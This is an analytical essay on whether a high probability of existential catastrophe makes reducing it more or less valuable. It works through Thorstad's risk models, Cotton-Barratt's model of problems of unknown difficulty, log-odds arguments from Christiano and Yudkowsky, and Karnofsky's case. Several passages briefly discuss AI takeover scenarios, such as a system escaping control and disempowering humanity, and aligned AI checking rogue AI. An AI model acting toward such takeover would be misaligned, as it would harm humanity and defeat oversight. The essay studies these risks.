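Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. With a total risk of 20% per century, most of the estimates exceed this benchmark, some by a factor of thousands. If the program lowers the biological risk only this century, even the top row rises to between $250 and $1,000.

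The lowest cost estimate rises 400-fold, from 12.5 cents to $50, because of the risk in later centuries. Other dangers in the same century explain almost none of this increase. To keep the model simple, Thorstad assumes that a biological catastrophe and another kind never happen in the same century, so reducing biological risk raises that century's chance of survival by the same amount. If he had treated the two as independent, a background risk of 20% would have raised the cost by only a quarter.

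*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that background risk lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe, but argues that it doesn't lower it by enough to make it small. Nobody should be certain that the risk will stay high, because advanced AI might bring it close to zero for good. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that such lasting safety is possible and, if it is, only a 10% chance that humanity would survive other dangers long enough to reach it. Preventing a catastrophe today would then be worth a hundredth as much as if safety were sure to follow. If the future could hold as many as 10⁵² people, a hundredth of its value is still enormous.

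A commenter objected that the case for reducing existential risk now needs the extra premise that powerful technology, used well, can remove nearly all the other risks. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible won't accept this premise, and the commenter thought it would put off many funders too. Another commenter thought that settling many star systems was a better reason to expect lasting safety, since a single disaster would be unlikely to destroy them all.

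The reply exposes a weakness in a model that keeps the risk fixed forever, since even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of the future's expected value. But it relies on the future being astronomically large, and people who distrust Pascal's muggings have reason to be wary of an argument that needs such numbers. If the future is smaller, a discount by a factor of 100 can easily determine whether a project is worth funding. A project that would save a year of life for $2 if safety were sure to follow would cost $200 per year of life after the discount, twice Thorstad's benchmark for global health.

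## Does a high risk that recurs every century make reducing it worth less?

Thorstad's cost estimates rose mainly because of dangers in later centuries. A recurring risk, one that humanity faces in every period, adds up over time. If there is a 20% chance of extinction in each century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, about an 11% chance of surviving ten, and one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Much smaller risks also add up over longer timespans. In an example from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a risk of only 0.001% every thousand years leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years.

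This cumulative risk matters to people who want to prevent extinction now, because nearly everything they hope to save lies in later centuries. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses it to challenge anyone who believes both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad argues that under most assumptions, high risk is a reason to doubt that reducing it is so valuable, although people usually take it as a reason to believe this. He grants his opponents that future people matter as much as present people and that actions should be judged by their expected value, then calculates what reducing the risk is worth.

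### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord and calls the Simple Model. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing after extinction has any value. The future's expected value is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

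Suppose a project lowers the risk in this century and has no effect on later ones. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself, worth v, and then faces the same future as before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Escaping catastrophe this century is therefore worth the sum of these, v ÷ r, whereas for a one-off risk it was worth a fixed amount, V. The value v ÷ r shrinks as the risk grows, from 50v at a risk of 2% to 5v at 20%.

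An absolute cut of d percentage points adds d to the chance of surviving this century, so it is worth

d × v ÷ r

A relative cut that removes a share f of the risk adds f × r to the chance of survival, so it is worth

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

If a project cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, r cancels, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but lowers the expected value of the future by the same factor. Halving the risk is worth 0.5v whether it starts at 20% or 2%. If the project instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes the project worth less. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk starts at 2%, but 0.05v if it starts at 20%.

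Neither kind of cut can be worth more than v, because no project can remove more than all of this century's risk. Thorstad gives the example of an action that removes a trillionth of that risk. In the Simple Model, this action is worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, or about a hundredth of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

But v is still large, since ten billion people living for a century is a trillion years of life. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life, a project that removed a ten-thousandth of this century's risk would be worth up to $10 billion. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. In the Simple Model, the size of the future isn't enough to put such work ahead of other good causes, so it has to be judged by the same standards as they are.

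### Better centuries and longer-lasting cuts

The assumption that every century is worth the same is an obvious place to object, since later centuries may have more people living better lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. With quadratic growth, it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times, as might happen if people settled space in every direction at once. Here is what removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth in each case:

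| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes the project more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger for optimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to reach the later, more valuable centuries. With linear growth, the project is worth f × v ÷ r, so someone who thinks the risk is ten times higher should value it at a tenth as much. With quadratic growth, it is worth f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r², so they should value it at roughly a hundredth as much.

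Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and because the expansion would have to start soon to help. He thinks endless exponential growth is even less plausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

A project might also lower the risk in later centuries. Surprisingly, this does little for a pessimist. Removing all the risk for the next N centuries is worth only N × v, because once they are over humanity faces the same dangers as before. If a project removes a share f of the risk in every century forever, its value is

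f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r

The formula again divides by r, so a permanent cut is worth less when the risk is higher. If r is 20% per century, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and even cutting it by nine tenths is worth only 45 centuries.

The answer changes if the project brings the risk down to a fixed level instead of removing a fixed share. If it lowers the risk to 0.1% per century forever, the future is worth 999v, whatever the risk was before. That is a gain of 995v if the risk was 20% and 950v if it was 2%. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper makes this point and adds that a pessimist needs a much larger reduction to reach the same level. A pessimist and an optimist should therefore roughly agree on the value of reaching lasting safety, though the pessimist may think it is much harder to reach.

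Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Thorstad's by studying impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* starts from the idea that people care less about later benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. People who care only about themselves have no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everybody else. People who care about their descendants do, because having children can partly make up for their own death but doesn't protect against extinction. In the paper's model, if a family cares equally about every generation and its size stays the same, only the chance of extinction makes it impatient, not the chance of individual death. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

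This argument is convincing for long-term investments. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 95% of its value, but at 2% a year it keeps only 36%. A person with a high p(doom) therefore has reason to prefer safety work that pays off soon. The argument is a less convincing reason to do no safety work, because a project that lowers the risk also removes some of the reason for impatience. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular intervention will work, and anyone seriously considering a project to reduce AI risk is asking whether that project will work.

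### A dangerous period that ends

People can warn about existential risk without believing that it will stay at 20% forever. Many of them hold the time of perils hypothesis, the view that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. Thorstad takes the idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations inventing the means to destroy themselves before learning to control those means. Thorstad considers the hypothesis the best way to reconcile a high risk with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

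In Thorstad's model, the danger lasts for N centuries, each with risk r. If humanity gets through them all, it reaches a safer future worth V_SAFE. A project that removes a share f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries. It can't exceed f × v, so it is usually small. Most of the value comes from the part after the plus sign. The project saves humanity from extinction this century with probability f × r. Humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and gains V_SAFE if it does.

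How large V_SAFE is depends on how much risk remains. If later centuries carry a risk of 1% each, it is 99v, and if they carry 0.01%, it is 9,999v. Thorstad calculated the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%:

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
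| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the project is worth only about 0.1v, the same as in the Simple Model, whichever of these levels the risk later falls to. For the project to be extremely valuable, the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards must be tiny.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only the weekend and a long, happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. Halving Saturday's risk would raise the chance of survival from 64% to 72%. If the danger lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do about today's risk. They would do better to spend the money enjoying the time they have left.

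Thorstad's table holds the risk during the dangerous period at 20%, so it can't settle whether a higher risk makes the project more or less valuable. The paper doesn't work this out, but a little calculus does. The part of the formula that depends on r is r(1 − r)^(N−1), and its rate of change as r increases is

(1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − N × r)

This is positive when r is below 1 ÷ N and negative when r is above it. The value of a relative cut therefore rises with the risk at first, peaks at r = 1 ÷ N, and then falls. With two dangerous centuries, the peak is at a risk of 50% per century. With five it is at 20%, and with ten it is at 10%. The table below gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if later centuries carry a risk of 0.01%:

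| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 5% per century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 50% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 50v | 200v | 500v |
| 2 centuries | 48v | 160v | 250v |
| 5 centuries | 41v | 82v | 31v |
| 10 centuries | 32v | 27v | 1.1v |

If only one century is dangerous, the risk is one-off and the main term becomes r × f × V_SAFE, so the value of a relative cut rises in proportion to the risk. An absolute cut of d points is worth d × V_SAFE however high the risk is. If more than one century is dangerous, an absolute cut is worth about d × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE, which falls as r rises.

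The peak corresponds to a total extinction risk of 75% if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 67% if it lasts five, and a little over 63% if it lasts very long. So someone who thinks humanity has at least a 37% chance of surviving the whole period should value a relative cut in risk more if the risk is slightly higher. This assumes that the risk is the same in every dangerous century and that V_SAFE is large. Many people with a worryingly high p(doom) meet that condition, and Thorstad's warning about pessimism doesn't hold for them if they are right that safety will follow the dangerous period.

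### Will the danger end?

Thorstad thinks they have little reason to expect this. For reducing existential risk to be astronomically valuable, the risk might have to fall from 20% per century to about 0.01%, a 2,000-fold drop, within a few centuries. If risk is high now because people have invented powerful technology, later and more powerful technology could just as easily raise it further. Thorstad looks at three arguments that risk will fall instead.

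One argument is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to learn prudence and patience, and he hopes unity will be among the virtues it acquires. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A unified world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as such a country, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. This seems too pessimistic about unity, which could also end the rivalries that make governments take risks.

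Another argument, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that people will pay for safety as they get richer, because each extra bit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his economic model, the risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero, as some economists think pollution does when countries become wealthy. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while people who worry about AI and engineered pandemics blame technology. Research meant to make people safer can also create new dangers. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids from Earth could also steer them toward it, and Ord has advised against developing one. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, which pessimists say it has failed to do so far.

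The last argument is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be better protected, but they are probably thousands of years away.

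These objections show that safety is far from certain, but *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a small chance of it may be enough for the long future to matter. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to stop biological attacks, space settlement to limit local disasters, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI. AI systems could also enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and argues that the long future would stop mattering only if a person were more than 99% sure it won't happen.

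Thorstad's own figures support this. Suppose someone has a 90% credence that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 10% credence that it drops to 0.01% after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% and 160v if it drops, so its expected value is about 16v. With only a 1% credence in the drop, the expected value is still about 1.7v, or 17 times the value in the Simple Model.

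*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, uses a credence of 5% or 10% that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%, and the answer was that this was a subjective judgment. In the example above, the project is worth about 0.9v with a credence of 0.5% and about 80v with a credence of 50%. People who agree on r can therefore disagree almost a hundredfold about a project's value because they can only guess this credence.

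Shulman also cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when nobody knows the right discount rate, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the distant future counts. The same reasoning applies to extinction risk. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% forever or 0.1% forever. In the Simple Model, the future is worth 4v in the first case and 999v in the second, an average of about 500v. A constant risk of 10%, which is about the average of the two risks, would make the future worth only 9v.

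This makes the future more valuable, but it doesn't always make reducing the risk more valuable. In the Simple Model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether r is 20% or 0.1%, so it is still worth 0.1v if we don't know which is true. Multiplying the average risk removed by the average value of the future again gives the wrong answer, about 5v, because the future is long mainly when the risk is low, and then the project has little risk to remove.

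To think that reducing the risk is worth a great deal, a person needs to give some credence to a future in which the risk is high now and low later. Believing only that the risk might be low is not enough, because the same project has to both remove a lot of risk and save a long future. The time of perils hypothesis describes a future where it can, which is why it matters so much whether the hypothesis is true.

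Some critics go further and say it is strange to assume a constant risk. Survival is evidence of safety. In the example with risks of 20% and 0.1%, people who saw humanity last another ten centuries should lower their estimate of the risk from about 10% to about 2%, even if the real danger hadn't changed. *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticizes a well-known British review of climate economics for assuming a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, which would give humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

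The same reply distinguishes ongoing risks, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. If superintelligence is possible, humanity may have to survive its arrival only once, and if it is impossible, it poses no risk. Treating it as a new danger in every century would greatly overstate the cumulative risk.

Others think the danger will persist. *the discount rate is not zero*, the essay that Shulman was originally answering, argues that existing threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology gets easier to obtain. It estimates humanity's expected remaining lifespan at 8,200 years. One reader raised a different problem with estimates of lasting safety. Even if everyone agreed that extinction was possible only in the next ten years, a project that prevented it in that period might only postpone it by a second rather than secure the whole future. With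 ten billion people alive, that second would add just 317 years of life in total. A claim that a project reduces near-term risk is therefore incomplete unless it also explains what happens afterwards.

### What richer models change

A model that measures risk by the century is coarse for a danger that may arrive within a decade. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model to use years instead. In one example, the risk of extinction is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, and the universe lasts for 10,000 years. Halving the risk for only the next five years would then be worth about 28.6 years of a world like today's.

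The report combines five ways that value might grow with four ways that risk might change. In addition to a constant risk and a single dangerous period, it includes a risk that gradually declines and a future with two dangerous periods separated by a safer one. These are some of its results for a tiny action that removes a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, measured in years of today's world:

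| How the risk changes | Value stays constant | Value grows quadratically | Value grows cubically | Value grows fast up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If there is one dangerous period, changing from constant value to cubic growth makes the same action about six million times more valuable. Even changing p(doom) from 1% to 99% would have a far smaller effect. In the last column, the action is worth 180 years of today's world even if the risk is constant, because the model includes a period of explosive growth that humanity might reach before a catastrophe. Thorstad's pessimistic results therefore depend partly on the assumption that value grows slowly.

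A second dangerous period lowers the value of the action by only about a fifth, because humanity has a long safe period before it and a good chance of surviving it. If the action's effects last 2,000 years, a second dangerous period raises the action's value, by about a fifth when value is constant, because the action then protects people in both periods.

Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects will have effects lasting more than 50 years. New governments repeal laws, technology changes, and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later. Extending the effects also has diminishing returns if the risk stays constant, because humanity may not survive into the later years.

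The gradual decline in the table barely improves on a constant risk when value is constant. Its results depend on how quickly the risk falls and how much remains, so anyone who argues that humanity will slowly get safer also needs to say how safe and how soon.

### The case that Thorstad leaves out

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Thorstad's reason is that assessing this argument depends on questions about AI that are too hard to address in one paper. That is fair, but it leaves out the arrival of superintelligence, which is what most estimates of p(doom) are about. If that arrival goes well, it may make humanity safe.

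*The discount rate is not zero* suggests that an AI system could behave well at first and go wrong later, or fall into the wrong hands, so people would have to guard it indefinitely, as they guard nuclear weapons. In the discussion under the essay, one reader thought attacks by dangerous AI systems could leave a risk of 1–5% per century even in a world that also had safe ones. Someone else replied that a rogue system would have no room to grow in a world already full of safe ones, since there could be trillions of them for every human alive today. They put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, excluding the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might turn off.

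Suppose the arrival of advanced AI carries a one-off risk of 20% this century, and a project would remove a tenth of it. If the risk in every later century is 1%, the project is worth about 2v. If it is 5%, the project is worth about 0.4v, and if it is one in a million, the project is worth about 20,000v. Doubling p(doom) from 20% to 40% would double each of these figures. Disagreement about the risk in later centuries, which p(doom) does not measure, can change the project's value by a factor of 10,000 or more.

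AI might also be a one-off danger without protecting people from anything else. Let a be the one-off risk from AI and b the risk from all other sources, which recurs every century. Removing a share f of the AI risk is then worth f × a × (1 − b) × v ÷ b. This value rises with the AI risk and falls with the risk from other sources. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point is worth 0.99v if b is 1% and 0.09v if b is 10%, whatever the initial AI risk. In this model, people have reason to think AI safety matters less if they become more pessimistic about other risks, but not if they become more pessimistic about AI.

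Suppose three people each put the risk from AI this century at 20%, and alarming news makes them all raise it to 40%. Ana thinks the danger will be over by the end of the century, so she should now value a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk twice as highly as before. Ben thinks every later century will be just as dangerous as this one, so he should value the project exactly as he did before. Chloe expects five centuries of danger followed by lasting safety, so the project's value to her should fall by more than a third. Their probabilities match both before and after the news, so the probability alone doesn't determine whether reducing the risk has become more or less worthwhile.

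## Does the overall probability show how much difference more effort would make?

Ana, Ben and Chloe each considered a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk. With real projects we don't know that figure, and a defender of p(doom) could argue that the overall probability helps us estimate it. Someone who puts the risk at 99% seems to think the problem is close to hopeless, and someone who puts it at 1% seems to think it is nearly solved, so in both cases a little more work sounds pointless. At 50%, the outcome sounds open. If this is right, the overall probability is evidence about tractability, which is how far extra work would solve a problem.

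### An unknown requirement

The model in Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) can test whether the overall probability shows how much difference more effort would make. It covers problems that bring no benefit until somebody solves them, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, when nobody knows how much work that will take, even to the nearest factor of ten.

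For AI, suppose humanity avoids catastrophe if the total effort that goes into safety, e, is at least as large as some requirement, R. Then

overall probability of catastrophe = chance that R is greater than e

A little more effort averts the catastrophe only if R lies just above e, where the old total falls short and the new one is enough:

marginal effect = chance that R lies between e and e plus the extra effort

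The marginal effect of a small addition of effort is about the probability density of R at e, multiplied by the size of the addition. It depends only on the probability of requirements just above e, while the overall probability includes every requirement above e.

Suppose the world is on course to supply 10,000 researcher-years, and a funder could add 1,000 more. The table shows what four forecasters should expect. Where it gives a single range, each doubling within it is equally likely to contain R, as in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*.

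| Years of work that might be required | Overall probability of catastrophe | Points removed by 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 10 to 10 million | 50% | 0.7 |
| Either under 1,000 or over 1 million, with equal chances | 50% | 0 |
| 9,000 to 26,000 | 90% | 9.0 |

The first three forecasters have the same p(doom) but disagree completely about how much difference the funder's money would make. The third thinks the problem is either easy enough that the world will solve it anyway or much too hard to solve. The fourth has the highest p(doom) and the best reason to pay for more work.

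The fourth forecaster claims to know a great deal, though. By Cotton-Barratt's test, someone is deeply uncertain about a problem's difficulty if they give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. If that chance is spread evenly across the range, 10% more effort removes at most about 1.2 percentage points of risk and doubling the effort removes at most about nine, whatever the overall probability is.

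Bad news can also either raise or lower the marginal effect. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt about problems that may be impossible, and the answer was to multiply the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. Suppose the first forecaster decides there is a 50% chance that no amount of work would be enough. The overall probability rises from 50% to 75%, and the funder's contribution falls from 2.1 points to one. Suppose instead the forecaster learns that the first 5,000 years of work can't be enough. The overall probability rises to 77%, close to the 75% in the first case, but the funder's contribution grows to 3.2 points.

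How much effort people will make may be as uncertain as how much alignment requires. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger discusses a graph by Chris Olah, a colleague, on how hard it may be to align superintelligent AI. The possibilities include trivial, as hard as building the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo program, and as hard as settling P versus NP, a notoriously difficult computer science problem. Hubinger expects people to succeed if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, but thinks it is still very possible that it is as hard as Apollo. In reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity could fail even at the easier task unless governments and developers take the danger more seriously.

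Two people can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50%, one because preventing it may take a lot of work and the other because developers may do too little. Suppose the second person is sure that 5,000 years of work would be enough, but thinks developers are equally likely to put in 1,000 or 10,000. Funding another 1,000 years of research would leave the risk at 50%, while persuading developers to make the larger effort would eliminate it.

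### When people agree on the shape

The overall probability is more informative among people whose uncertainty has the same shape. Cotton-Barratt describes a shape that suits somebody who knows almost nothing about a problem except that the effort so far, z, hasn't solved it. The chance that the requirement is greater than e is then

(z ÷ e)^α

where α is a constant that is lower for harder problems. Anyone who knows z and e can work out α from the overall probability, and then work out the marginal effect from α. Suppose the world will end up spending ten times as much as it has spent so far. Raising that total by 10% removes 0.9 percentage points of risk if the overall probability is 10%, 1.4 if it is 50%, and 0.4 if it is 90%. The effect is largest at about 37%.

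The shape that people in the AI debate usually have in mind is the logistic curve, which looks like a flattened S. At the bottom, where the effort is far too small, more work hardly changes the chance of survival. The curve is steepest where that chance is 50%, and it levels off again near certainty. One more unit of effort lowers the risk by about

p × (1 − p) ÷ s

where p is the overall probability and s measures how unsure the person is about the requirement. People with the same s can calculate the marginal effect from p alone. If one person's s is ten times another's, they disagree tenfold about the marginal effect even if both put p at 50%.

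### Counting progress in bits

The logistic curve becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so they are 4 to 1 at a risk of 20% and 1 to 99 at a risk of 99%. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. If the curve is logistic, a unit of effort adds the same number of bits whatever the starting risk.

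In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on log-odds, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why log-odds might help people who disagree about p(doom). Suppose Christiano puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then have a major success on a problem that both consider very important. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Christiano would then think the research had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would think it had removed about a hundredth of it.

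Christiano and Yudkowsky almost agree about the size of the gain when it is measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Christiano's odds of survival rose from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a gain of 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's rose from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98, a gain of 1.0. They disagree about how much else has to go right. Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, but it raises the chance of guessing the whole combination much more if there are only three.

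To turn bits back into percentage points, let L be the natural logarithm of the odds of survival. Then p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(L)), and the rate of change of p as L increases is −p × (1 − p). A small gain in log-odds therefore lowers the risk by

p × (1 − p) × gain

with the gain in natural units, of which a bit is about 0.69.

| Risk before the gain | p × (1 − p) | Points removed by a tenth of a bit | Points removed by a whole bit |
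|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The level of risk matters here. The same small amount of progress does 25 times as much good when the probability of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

Most of that difference is at the extremes, however. Between 10% and 90%, the factor never drops below 0.09, so people anywhere in that range should agree to within a factor of three on what a small gain is worth. But at the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, a small gain is worth about an eighth of what it is worth at the AI experts' 3%, and about 1/66 of what it is worth at 50%.

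The factor is also the same for small gains from any safety project, so a donor can't use it to find which project adds the most bits.

Christiano thinks it is much easier to agree about bits than about shares of the risk. This is plausible when people differ mainly about how far away success is. A reader gave the example of plane crash survivors swimming for a shore that might be a few miles away or a thousand. The survivors can all agree on how far they have swum. But people who differ in how unsure they are, like the first two forecasters in the earlier table, won't agree on the bits either.

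### Dying with dignity and succeeding without it

Yudkowsky turned to log-odds out of pessimism. In a half-joking essay, he declared survival out of reach and proposed that people instead help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured in bits of log-odds. Doubling a tiny chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%" after rounding, which doesn't motivate anyone, but in bits it counts as much as any other doubling.

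Another purpose was to discourage wishful thinking. People who believe humanity is doomed in most futures may be tempted to assume that some long shot will work, because nothing matters in the futures where it doesn't. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption, and soon they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. Desperate schemes also tend to do harm. It is better to make modest improvements that would let humanity take advantage of good luck if it came.

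Modest improvements could in principle add up. From a 1% chance of survival, the first bit (a doubling of the odds) adds only one percentage point, but seven bits bring the chance to 56%, and the seventh alone adds 17 points. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this. A reader also pointed out that anyone who expects to gain those bits should raise their estimate now, because an overall probability is supposed to include expected progress.

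Treating added bits as the goal can lead to bad choices. The same reader gave an example in which one plan guarantees a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to produce a chance of 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%, but maximizing average log-odds would favor the first. Yudkowsky replied by comparing bits to a gambler's stake. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, even though the bet is favorable. Bits help in choosing the next move, but the ultimate goal is still to raise the probability of survival.

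Even Yudkowsky used the level of risk to decide how hard to work. He pushed himself hardest, to the point of some burnout, when survival looked about 50% likely, and by 2022 he was trying a little less hard. The level of risk is less useful for deciding what to work on. In 2024 MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. A high p(doom) can't explain that change by itself, because it lowers the value of a small gain from both research and policy.

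Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered in 2023 by arguing for "success without dignity". He thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the danger stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He also thought things could go many different ways, and that this is the situation in which "marginal effort is most valuable".

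Karnofsky's reason was that AI systems about as capable as people might be easy to align, perhaps with simple checks such as training some systems to argue that others are dangerous. If safe systems then greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, they could do safety research and help enforce safety standards. These protections could prevent a catastrophe even if they were messy and had gaps.

He granted that AI might race past human ability before anyone could use such helpers, that dangerous aims might come along with human-level ability, and that outnumbered attackers might still beat defenders. He put each of these below 50%, but at least one could still be likely. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%.

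Karnofsky took being in the middle of the curve to mean that many ordinary kinds of work could help, including better security and good relations with regulators. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little except buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. But Karnofsky also wrote that humanity could be doomed even if the ordinary work goes as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and fine even if it goes as badly as possible. If the work makes no difference in most futures for either of these reasons, a middling p(doom) is not evidence that effort matters much.

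### One number, two worlds

Suppose a forecaster thinks we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the first, AI is easy to make safe and the risk is 1%. In the second, it is very hard and the risk is 99%. The overall probability is 50%, for which the table gives a factor of 0.25. But the factor is 0.0099 in both worlds, and therefore on average. A small gain in log-odds therefore reduces the risk by only about a twenty-fifth as much as we would calculate from the overall probability.

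There is an exact rule for this. If a project adds the same small number of bits in every world, then

average factor = P × (1 − P) − variance of the risk across worlds

where P is the overall probability. Here the variance is 0.49², or 0.2401, and 0.25 − 0.2401 = 0.0099. Since a variance can't be negative, the overall probability sets a ceiling on how much a small gain can be worth. An estimate very close to 0% or 100% therefore does show that small gains are worth little. An estimate of 50% shows only that the factor is somewhere between zero and 0.25.

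A larger effort could still matter a great deal in the harder world. Seven bits would lower the risk there from 99% to about 44%, and the overall probability from 50% to 22%. If the risk were simply 50%, the same seven bits would lower it to under 1%.

### Froolow's attempt to dissolve AI risk

In 2022, a health economist who writes as Froolow focused an analysis on the spread of possible risks for one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. The analysis was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for changing its estimates of AI risk. It borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to "dissolve" the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations.

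Froolow started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires a chain of steps, such as alignment proving hard and people failing to contain a system that seeks power. Forty-two readers of forums and blogs where people discuss AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers.

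About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%, while around 5% put it at 50% or more. The distribution is lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't change the result. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the forecasts' log-odds, while the ordinary average was 9.65%.

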